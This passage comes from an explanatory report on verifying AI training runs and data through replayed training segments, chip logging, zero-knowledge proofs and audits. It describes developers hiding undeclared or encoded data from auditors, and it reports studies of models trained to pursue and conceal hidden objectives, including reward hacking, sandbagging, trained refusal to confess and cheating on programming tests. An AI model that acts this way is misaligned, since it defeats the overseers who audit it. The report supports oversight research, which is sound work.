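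If the transcript is accurate, this figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the record. The auditor only has to run the model, and can test a random 1% of the records in each segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The auditor still needs the checkpoints and the claimed data order, but not the hardware for retraining.

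Researchers tried this test on GPT-2 and on the public checkpoints of EleutherAI's Pythia models. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. The test detected transcripts that joined two separate runs and fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones. It also flagged segments where the developer had skipped even a small share of the declared data. But it estimates the missing share from a sample, so it would not detect a few missing records among millions.

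The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the auditor has no copy of the undeclared records. This is its biggest weakness for a pathogen audit, where the developer would want to hide documents it used and has little reason to claim others. When Choi and colleagues secretly added code from GitHub to one segment, equal to 5% of its data, the memorisation figures looked normal. However, the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and rerunning its training confirmed the problem. A modest addition to a few segments could escape both checks, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. An auditor with their own collection of pathogen papers could look for sudden drops in the model's loss on those papers, but this would help only with documents in the collection.

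Other statistics have similar limits. Nguyen and colleagues recorded measures such as the size and spread of the weight updates at every step, then tested fabricated runs that copied these measures from genuine training. The fabricated runs looked no more suspicious than honest ones to any detector they tried, and only rerunning segments of the training exposed them. *OVIG* (2026) also concludes that signs of data use in a finished model don't establish that the developer followed the declared training process.

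Tests that need little compute are still useful because an auditor can apply them to every segment of a training transcript. A transcript that joins two runs may contain only one false segment, which repeating randomly chosen segments would probably miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends running low-compute tests on every segment as the better defence.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training step and repeats about 1% of them, chosen at random, while training continues. For each step, it takes and signs fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. Someone with the record can later check whether the developer used a particular document. In the paper's tests, the system reliably caught added data that the memorisation test often missed. It made training on several GPUs take at most 19% longer for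 models with up to 2 billion weights.

In those tests, the undeclared text was spread evenly over the run, so the system had many chances to find it. If a developer put all of it into one step, repeating 1% of the steps would catch it about 1% of the time. The system runs on the developer's own machines. For speed, it relies on a disguised program that takes the fingerprints and signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, which is their first use for the system, but it is a weak basis for auditing a large AI company, which has the engineers and the motive to break the program.

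### Training runs the developer doesn't report

Even a perfect transcript is useless if it describes the wrong model. The auditor can check that the hash of the last checkpoint matches the model customers use, but this doesn't reveal whether the developer secretly trained a second model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that governments monitor the chips to address this.

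Under this proposal, each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in its memory and store a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it. Inspectors would pick chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to supply a transcript of a training run that leads to the hashed weights. Governments would also keep a register of who owns which chips, so that a developer couldn't train on unreported ones.

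Large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 chips that each save a copy about every ten days, and estimates how many chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run within a month of its end. A run of about 10^26 operations would require 60. A run the size of GPT-3, which used about 400 times less computing, would require 24,300.

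Nobody can use this system yet, because it needs changes to the chips' built-in software and many existing chips lack the necessary security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such logging is one to five years away. Shavit also leaves open how to make transcripts hard enough to forge, a problem that Choi and colleagues took up later in 2023.

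### Where to repeat the segments

The simplest place to rerun a segment of training is the auditor's own computer, as in the system by Xia and colleagues. The auditor then receives training batches and complete checkpoints. Even one segment from late in training includes a checkpoint that is nearly the finished model, so a developer that guards its weights would refuse.

The auditor could instead submit the repetition as a remote query. The developer would run it and return only "match" or "no match". But in OpenMined's simplest setup, the developer could return "match" regardless of the actual result.

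Shavit proposes a cluster of computers that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The developer first gives the auditor only hashes of the transcript. Later it brings the data and checkpoints to the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments, and reports whether they matched. The auditor could also run the pathogen search there. The search program would first recalculate the root of the whole dataset, so the count would come from the same data used in the repeated segments.

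Both sides would have to agree on who guards the cluster, as they would with a shared enclave. The cluster would also need suitable hardware, but the fixed arithmetic used for Open-1B would make this easier because a few machines could slowly repeat a step that originally ran on many.

Secure enclaves could reduce how much both sides need to trust the cluster's staff, but physical guards would still be needed. A developer could also train the whole model in enclaves that attest to the data used during training. This would remove the need to repeat any training, but the enclaves would have to span a very large cluster.

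Choi and colleagues suggest leaving most of the work with the developer. The auditor picks a segment, and the developer repeats it on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together. The auditor then picks one of the shorter stretches, and the developer does the same again. If each round divides a stretch into ten, three rounds reduce 1,000 steps to one, which the auditor can check on a small trusted machine. But if only one of the 1,000 steps is false and the auditor picks at random, they will probably check a genuine one. The auditor could decide where to look by running tests that need little compute on all the new checkpoints, though these tests are poor at finding added data.

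## Zero-knowledge proofs about training data and training

Checking a training run by repeating parts of it usually requires someone other than the developer to handle the data and checkpoints, and random checks will probably miss a single batch of undeclared documents. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid both problems because it can cover every step of the run while the data and weights stay on the developer's machines. But proving a training run still takes far more computation than the training itself.

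### What the developer holds and what the auditor receives

The developer holds the secret inputs, such as the training data and the weights, along with every intermediate number in the calculation. The auditor receives the claimed result, commitments to the secret inputs, and the proof, which is a file of a few kilobytes to about 20 megabytes. A public program accepts or rejects the proof. Unlike an attestation from an enclave, the proof doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer or on who holds the machine.

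Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, build their proofs on the sumcheck protocol, which shows how a small file can stand in for a huge calculation. Suppose a developer has committed to a secret table of four numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. It turns the table into a formula that gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1:

T(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

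The check then runs like this:

1. The developer adds T(x, 0) and T(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The auditor puts in 0 and 1 and gets 8 and 9, which add up to 17 as claimed.
2. The auditor picks a random value for x, say 10. The formula 8 + x gives 18, so the rest of the calculation must now add up to 18.
3. The developer sends T(10, y), which is −7 + 32y. The auditor puts in 0 and 1 and gets −7 and 25, which add up to 18.
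4. The auditor picks a random value for y, say 4, and gets 121. The developer proves that the committed table gives 121 at the single point (10, 4).

A developer who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 8 + 2x. When x is 10, this gives 28 instead of 18, so the developer has to defend 28. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false and true formulas give the same value only if the auditor happens to pick the crossing point. In a real system, the auditor picks from about 2^255 values. Without that lucky pick, the developer reaches the last step with a value that doesn't match its commitment, and can cheat only by breaking the commitment. Liang and colleagues estimate that their design gives about 127 bits of security, which corresponds to a chance of roughly one in 2^127 that cheating succeeds.

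For four numbers this is more work than adding them up. But each round halves the table, so a table of a billion numbers needs only 30 rounds. In a real proof, random masks hide the formulas. A hash of the earlier messages also replaces the auditor's random picks, so the developer can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

The commitments are the part most vulnerable to new discoveries in mathematics. Those in zkLLMPoT and ZKAUDIT use elliptic curves, though not the curves that signature schemes commonly use. If the weaknesses behind the recent US government warning extend to these curves, a developer could open a commitment to a false value and so prove a false result. The weights in zkLLMPoT's design would still be secret, because its commitments hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. Some proof systems use only hashes. Akgül and colleagues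 tested one, and its final proof was about 40% larger than the elliptic-curve version's.

### Rewriting a neural network in whole numbers

Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Neural networks use fractions, so the developer multiplies every value by a scale factor and rounds the result. With a scale factor of 1,000, for example, 0.5 becomes 500.

This can cause large errors in division. A classifier's last step, called softmax, divides each of several positive numbers by their total to get probabilities. In an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the numbers are 0.5 and 1, so the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. In scaled form, the numbers are 500 and 1,000 and their total is 1,500. Dividing and rounding gives 0 and 1, which is useless. If the program multiplies by 1,000 again before it divides, it gets 333 and 667.

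The proof system can't check a division directly, but it can check a multiplication. To show that a/c rounds to b, the developer supplies b and a remainder r, and proves that

2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

For 7/4, b is 2 and r is 2, and both sides equal 18. Earlier systems always rounded down, which is simpler. Rounding to the nearest number instead raised one image model's accuracy from 59.1% to 70.4%.

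Functions such as exponentials need another method. The developer looks up each value in a public table and proves that every input-output pair is in it. The auditor has to check the table too, since a developer who chose it could change what the network computes. A larger scale factor makes the arithmetic more precise but needs larger tables. In ZKAUDIT, each doubling of the scale factor nearly doubled the proving time. At the largest scale factor, the image models were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary arithmetic.

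Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, which avoids the rounding differences that complicate repeated training. However, the developer has to do its real training in whole-number arithmetic, because an exact proof can't cover weights from an ordinary GPU run. Akgül and colleagues accept small deviations within published limits, but this gives the developer a little freedom within those limits.

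Proving is slow because the developer has to commit to the intermediate numbers as well as the inputs, using cryptographic operations that take far more computation than the original additions and multiplications. The auditor checks only a few random points, so the auditor's work hardly grows with the size of the calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* identifies functions that need lookup tables and conversions between number formats as the main sources of overhead in proofs about running a model. A proof about training must also cover the gradients and weight updates, and must repeat all of this for every training step.

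### ZKAUDIT

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed ZKAUDIT for exactly the kind of audit in which the auditor suspects the developer of lying. In the first stage, the developer proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed data:

1. The developer commits to each training record and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training uses the records.
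3. For each batch, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and that batch.
4. The developer publishes all the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

Each proof starts from the weights the previous one ended with, so the developer can't train on an undeclared batch in between without forging a proof.

In the second stage, the auditor sends an audit function F, which can be any program that takes the data and the weights as inputs. The developer runs F and publishes the result with a proof that F ran correctly on the same data and weights as in the first stage. The proof does not limit what the result reveals, so the developer still has to review F and can refuse to run it.

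The main test used MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the scale factor. Checking the 9-kilobyte proof took about 10 milliseconds. It cost as little as $282 in rented computing to prove the whole training of an image classifier whose accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinarily trained one.

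Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also priced several audits:

| Audit | What the developer has to prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | 600 of a film recommender's scores | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | 14,979 scores | $10.59 |
| Copyright | None of 1,020 training images closely resembles a rightsholder's image | $108 |
| Counterfactual | What the recommender would do after training on altered inputs | $8,456 |

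The censorship audit investigates whether a platform is hiding an item by measuring what share of other items the recommender scores below it. If the committed model ranks a film in the top tenth but users hardly ever see it, something other than the model is keeping it from them.

Scoring every item would be expensive on a large platform, so the auditor takes a random sample of N items. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share in the sample is off by ε or more:

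Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2Nε²)

For 90% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.1, which gives

N ≥ ln(20) / (2ε²) ≈ 3.0 / (2ε²)

An ε of 0.05 requires 600 samples, and an ε of 0.01 requires 14,979. Five times the precision therefore takes about 25 times as many samples and costs about 25 times as much. The actual errors in the tests were well below these bounds, at 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points respectively.

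The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue, so the method suits a platform with millions of items. The test used MovieLens, a public dataset with only 3,706 films. For a single user, scoring every film once would have given an exact answer for about $2.60, a quarter of the price of the more precise sample.

The counterfactual audit costs so much more because the developer has to prove the training twice, once with the original inputs and once with the altered ones. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is less than 0.1% of the average cost of a financial audit at a company in the S&P 500. That comparison is too favourable because the recommender in this audit was trained on about 900,000 film ratings, far fewer than such a company's system would use.

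By design, ZKAUDIT reveals the model's architecture, and its published commitments, one per record, reveal how many records there are.

### Proving a model's score instead of its training

ZKAUDIT proves training steps separately, so a run of a million steps would need about 9 gigabytes of proofs, which would take nearly three hours to check. Kaizen, another system from 2024, avoids this by folding the proofs together. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that with this method, each new proof covers the current step and the validity of the previous proof, so the auditor checks only the last one. The developer still has to prove every step, which takes about 15 minutes each with Kaizen for an image network with 10 million weights. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a network of similar size, but it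 left out softmax, which most classifiers need.

Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by not proving the training at all. In their system, published in October 2026, the developer proves how well a finished checkpoint performs on a test:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and what range of scores is acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
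4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score.

The developer has to fix the weights before it sees the texts, so it can't train on the test. For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second in every case. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models.

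Liang and colleagues estimated these times by measuring the main operations separately on artificial numbers, partly by interpolation, and adding up the results. They did not time a complete proof, which would also have to cover any operations they left out. Even at the measured speed, a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 14 hours on one GPU for the smaller models.

zkLLMPoT proves nothing about which data the developer used, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The training data isn't part of the proof, so two developers with completely different datasets could prove the same score. An auditor could ask for the model's loss on a particular text, but like other tests on a finished model, this can't reliably show whether the text was in the training data.

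Scores are better at revealing a large body of data than a small one. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor looking for pathogen data might notice a difference of that size, but a few dozen papers among billions of documents probably wouldn't visibly change the average.

The developer also sees the auditor's test texts, so the auditor can use a secret test only once. An enclave can protect both the test texts and the weights, but trusting hardware carries risks. The proof applies only to the committed checkpoint, and customers might be using a different one. The developer could attach a proof to every reply, but at these speeds proving a 512-token reply would take most of a minute, even with a small model.

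### Binding a proof to a described dataset

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the system of Akgül and colleagues, does cover the data. It proves that a model came from a public starting model by fine-tuning on a committed dataset. To reduce the work, it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains only two small tables of numbers, A and B:

new layer = W + B × A

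If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The proof has to cover updates to only those numbers, but it still has to account for the fixed weights in the computation of the model's outputs.

Each record's entry in the hash tree covers its text, source and licence, the version of the code that processed it, and labels such as "medical". Before training, the developer also publishes the hash of a manifest that lists the acceptable licences, the training settings and a limit for each type of data. For every training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the manifest, without revealing which records were in the batch. An auditor could therefore confirm, without seeing any examples, that no more than 5% of those in each pass carried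 the "medical" label.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving one training step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The auditor could check the final proof of the whole run in under 200 milliseconds. The proof correctly failed when they secretly changed the learning rate or another setting. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2 to 3% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

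The proving times are hard to interpret because Akgül and colleagues don't name the starting model or give its size. The times also look very short, given that the batches contained 64 examples and each proof covered the gradients and updates as well as the model's predictions. Liang and colleagues needed more than twice as long just to run a model with about a billion weights on a single shorter text.

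| System | Largest model tested | Time to prove | What it establishes about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAUDIT | 3.5 million weights | 47.5–328 seconds per image per step | The model came from the committed data and a known starting model |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Size not given | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | The same, and the data's labels meet the stated limits |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per text, for the operations covered | Nothing |

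*ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model to a dataset that an authorised party has signed, without proving each training step. The signature helps show who vouches for the data. But without a proof of the steps, it is hard to see how an auditor could rule out that the developer also used other data.

### How far this is from a frontier model

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, provide a firmer basis for an estimate because they name their models. They proved LoRA fine-tuning steps for six language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one NVIDIA A100 GPU. For the slowest, with 13 billion weights, a step on a single example took 249 seconds to prove plus 554 seconds for the commitments, or 803 seconds in total. Checking took less than four seconds.

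Ordinary training takes about six operations per weight per token. If the example had 2,048 tokens, a full training step on it would take about 1.6 × 10^14 operations, or a little over a second on the same GPU. Proving is therefore roughly 600 times as slow. If this ratio held for larger models, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $60 billion to prove, while repeating 1% of it would cost about $1 million. The true gap is probably wider, because Liao and colleagues proved updates only to the small LoRA tables, whereas pretraining updates every weight. The ratio would also be higher if the example had fewer than 2,048 tokens.

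zkLLMPoT comes closer to handling a frontier model, since it has to prove only one pass through the model for each test text. If the proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need nearly three hours per text. In the tests it grew more slowly than that. The commitment would take about a day and a half on one GPU. This is expensive but possible, at least on a cluster, although it answers a question about the model's performance and leaves the training data unexamined.

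Repeating the training is much more efficient than proving it in zero knowledge, for now. Srivastava and colleagues calculated that their method was about 220 times as efficient as Kaizen at verifying the training of the same type of image network. Liu and Sharma call zero-knowledge proofs of training usually too slow to be practical. But the proofs are improving fast. ZKAUDIT handled a model with 3.5 million weights in 2024, and a year later Liao and colleagues handled one about 3,700 times as large, helped by LoRA and a better GPU. Another improvement of that kind would make proofs of frontier training look much more feasible.

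Proofs of small fine-tuning jobs are already practical. At 803 seconds per example, proving one pass over 10,000 examples would take 93 days on one GPU, or about a day on 100 GPUs working on different steps. A hospital could reasonably ask for such a proof from a company that adapts a model to medical records. The proof would help less with the pathogen question, because it would not cover pretraining.

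An auditor could also skip the proof of training and ask only for a proof that a search ran correctly on the committed dataset. ZKAUDIT's copyright audit cost about 10 cents per image. At the same price per document, searching a billion documents would cost around $100 million, although a simple keyword search should be cheaper than comparing images with a neural network. Checking a random sample of 14,979 documents would cost about $1,600, but the result could be off by one percentage point, or ten million documents. A sample that small can help estimate how much of the dataset is code, but it is very unlikely to include any of a few pathogen papers.

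### What no proof supplies

A proof of training starts from the committed data, so it can't show that the developer described this data honestly. If the developer labels a pathogen paper "general", Verifiable Fine-Tuning won't count it toward the run's limit on medical documents, and the proof will still be valid. A developer could also commit to a version of the paper written in a simple code and train the model to read that code. A keyword search would then find nothing, and the proof of the search would be valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAUDIT also doesn't protect against poisoned data, meaning records designed to make the model misbehave.

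The data may also be incomplete even if no label is false. A proof that begins with a pre-trained model covers none of the data used to train that model, and Verifiable Fine-Tuning always begins with one. If a developer filters its documents before committing to them, the proof can't show what the filter removed or whether another model was trained on the rejected files. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that an auditor of a social media platform would need further proofs that the records came from the platform's database and that the developer converted them correctly into the model's input format. Those proofs still wouldn't detect a false entry in the database, because they would show only that the records match it.

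The audit function can be wrong too. Someone has to translate it into whole-number arithmetic, and the auditor has to confirm that the translation does the same thing as the original program. The original program may also be a poor test, like the search for "RSV" in the EleutherAI trial. A zero-knowledge proof of that search would have guaranteed that the developer reported the count correctly, but the count would still have reflected the search's errors.

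## What an auditor misses without seeing the data

A proof can guarantee that a search ran correctly, but someone still has to decide what to search for. Remote queries suit an auditor who already has a question, such as how many documents discuss a certain pathogen. An auditor who wants to find out what is wrong with a dataset usually has to read some of it, because people often recognise a problem only when they see it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content earlier users had overlooked.

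### The goblins at OpenAI

Reading a model's outputs can reveal changes that metrics miss, as one harmless case shows. In late 2025, ChatGPT started mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no test score or training metric pointed to the change. Users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check.

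| What OpenAI did | What it found | Could an outsider do it by remote query? |
|---|---|---|
| Users and staff read replies | Creatures kept turning up | No, but anyone can use ChatGPT |
| Counted the words before and after the launch of GPT-5.1 | "Goblin" rose by 175%, "gremlin" by 52% | Yes |
| Split the count by the personality users had chosen | The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies and 66.7% of goblins | Yes |
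| Compared the rewards that training gave to replies with and without the words | The reward for a nerdy style favoured the creatures in 76.2% of datasets | Yes, with access to training records |
| Searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 | Many goblins and gremlins, and later raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons | Yes for the goblins, probably not for the rest |

The Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. A remote query could have found that in one run, but only after somebody had thought to check for goblins. In the last step, OpenAI concluded that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. That probably took more reading too, because it is hard to judge from a count.

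Millions of people read ChatGPT's replies, so someone was likely to notice a strange pattern in them. But few people outside a developer read its training data, and an auditor without access to that data has to guess what it contains.

Some queries can find problems the auditor didn't think to look for. A program could list the hundred words whose use grew most after a launch, and "goblin" might have appeared without anyone searching for it. But the list would also include new product names and people in the news, and it would catch only problems that show up in single words. If a model started flattering its users in ordinary language, the list might not change at all.

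### Mock data, samples and summaries

Mock data can help an auditor think of questions about the structure of the records. For example, an auditor who saw a "personality" column in a mock chat log would have reason to split the counts by personality. But the contents are made up, so an auditor could read many mock replies without finding any mention of goblins.

A random sample of real documents is more useful, at least for common problems. The odds are the same as for random checks of a training run. A sample of 300 documents will probably include a flaw that affects 1% of the dataset, but not one that affects one document in 10,000. The auditor must also recognise the flaw, and a single mention of a goblin in 300 replies looks like a joke rather than a problem with the data.

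The developer will want to remove anything hazardous or personal from the sample before releasing it, but the auditor may need to see that material. The developer could at least report how many documents it removed and why. Even a small sample of user logs exposes real conversations.

A program could also group documents with similar content and release a short description and a count for each group. This would give the auditor an overview of the whole dataset, and an unexpected group, such as thousands of laboratory manuals, would suggest new questions. However, the overview would also reveal the data mixture, so the developer would want to keep the groups broad. A few pathogen papers would then be counted under "biology", and even if they formed their own group, added noise or a minimum group size would hide it. Grouping by topic would also have missed the goblins, which appeared in answers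 on all sorts of subjects.

These substitutes work best for problems that are common or have a topic of their own. For other problems, the auditor could read a small part of the data under supervision, in a room like the Census Bureau's, and then use remote queries to measure whatever they noticed across the whole dataset. The developer would have to let an outsider see some real documents but would not have to hand any over.

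### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested what auditors can find when nobody tells them what to look for. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a secret objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the designers did not intend. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

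*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could use only an API failed. This suggests that the extra access helps, but one team's failure could come from bad luck or less skill, and the comparison doesn't separate the value of the data from that of the weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, in which auditors without the training data correctly judged whether a model was hiding its abilities in only one case out of five. They were right in two out of five once they could train the models themselves. No team with the data took part for comparison.

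Anthropic later repeated the hidden-objective game with AI agents, which can play it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The keys to winning were interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read, and semantic search of the training data. Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agents, so the success rate may be too high, but the finding about tools fits the human teams' result.

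Checking a suspicion is the part of this work that an auditor could do most easily through approved remote queries. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the model to confirm it. An auditor with the same suspicion could submit a fixed set of questions and ask for one number, the share of replies that recommend bottled water.

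Interpretability tools could also run remotely, reading the weights on the developer's server and returning short descriptions of what was active inside the model. The reviewer would have to check any other output, because Casper and colleagues warn that some internal values, such as the weights multiplied by the signals passing through them, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Semantic search is the hardest part of the audit to do remotely. The program is simple, but it returns a list of documents, and the auditor needs to read them to think of the next search. A count of matching documents would be almost no help with that. Every round of searching would have to wait for the developer to review the results. The developer might also refuse to release any documents, in which case the auditor could use the search to confirm an idea but not to find a new one.

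An auditor can get some hints about training data from the model itself. Marks and colleagues introduced a method that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues tried an automated version on models that gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and behaved normally with everyone else. When the models wrote as users, they invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. An AI investigator rarely found the favouritism without these messages, but when it saw them, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with one such model and 14 of 16 with another.

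This method needs control over the raw text that goes into the model, which a remote query could allow but an ordinary chat service may not. It is also unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on examples of the hidden behaviour and then trained them more strongly not to confess. Such methods lost most of their advantage on these models.

### An AI model as the reader

An AI model inside the protected environment could search the data, read what it found and search again, thousands of times, without anyone at the developer or the auditor seeing a document. This would remove the slowest part of the hidden-objective game.

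The evidence is mixed on how well AI models identify possible problems without being told what to look for. Anthropic's agents tended to fixate on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose from 13% to 42%, so an auditor should probably use many agents and pool their findings too.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. In each attempt, it could make ten guesses about a model, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the models' internals did less well on average, though some helped with particular behaviours.

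The investigator often had the evidence and misread it. One model became more and more excited as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A tool detected signs of competitive programming, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that coming up with the right hypothesis is hard, though checking one is easy. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably do better. It examined models rather than training data, but an AI reader searching documents would face the same difficulty.

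The developer has its own reason to hesitate, because a model that reads the data could include any secret it has seen in a written report. The model could instead return only suggested queries, such as "count the replies that mention mythical creatures". The developer would review each suggestion like any other query, and the auditor would learn that creatures might be worth counting without seeing any conversations. The auditor should choose the model, since a developer could otherwise supply one that overlooks awkward material.

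### Trading access for queries and computing

Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as auditors to measure how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, more queries, and more computing power. They varied the auditor network's size to represent computing power, and its access ranged from the model's answer alone to several of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. They ran every combination 64 times.

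| | Estimating unfairness | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to find | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
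| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the auditing network | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | About 1,200 to 30,000 weights |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger network | Access to internals | The hidden layer nearest the output |

For unfairness, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network had at least 10,000 weights. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. It makes sense that more queries help, because the unfairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, and averages of more answers are more accurate.

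For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it finds a randomly chosen bad answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 on manipulated answers, however many queries it had. Seeing the raw number behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access often found the honest answer more suspicious than the bad one.

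In lie detection, an auditor could partly make up for having no access to a model's hidden layers by collecting more replies. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and one hidden layer. So a developer that refused access to the hidden layers could provide many more replies instead, and the auditor would do almost as well as with 100 replies and one layer. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. How much the extra replies helped depended on the model, and for Mistral's model they could fully make up for the missing layers.

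Those scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, where someone had instructed the model to deceive. With all the data and full access, the auditor scored an average of 0.99 on these lies but 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model claiming not to know something after a user stated a harmful purpose. More training examples usually slightly lowered its scores on those other kinds.

The tests don't show how much access to training data would help an auditor. "Data" in this work means queries to the finished model, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to the training data for future research. They could test this by adding a level of access to the lie detection task, for example by letting some auditors search the documents the model learned from.

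Remote queries could make the trade easier to negotiate. The auditor's network could run on the developer's server and read the hidden layers, and only the result would leave the server. But an auditor testing for manipulated answers already suspects the developer of substituting one answer for another, and a developer that runs the test unchecked could substitute the result too. This kind of audit would therefore need an enclave or a proof.

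### The dispute over black-box access

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal computations and train it further. Casper and colleagues also define "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

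A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. The tests can show that a failure exists, but passing them doesn't rule out failures on other inputs. For example, an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics might find no difference between its replies to conservatives and liberals, even though other questions would have revealed one. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which side the user was on.

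Training the model further can also bring back dangerous abilities that the developer had suppressed. Access to the data helps auditors trace a problem to its source. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded more often when the model's visible reasoning included a mention of its hidden bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Auditors can't count on such a mention, which is another reason not to rely on outputs alone.

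Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum and add more when the audit's purpose requires it. Black-box tests examine the model people will use, work on any design, and expose few trade secrets. Training data can't settle how a model behaves, because developers can train very different models on the same data. In an earlier article in *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues ask whether access to the training data would help an auditor check that a system meets the required criteria, and answer "In short, no". Their example is a hiring system that may discriminate. The answer would be different for the pathogen audit, where the question is about the data itself.

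To decide how much more access an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a statistical test. Let f be the model and g a measure of how far it breaks a rule. The model complies if

g(f) ≤ 0

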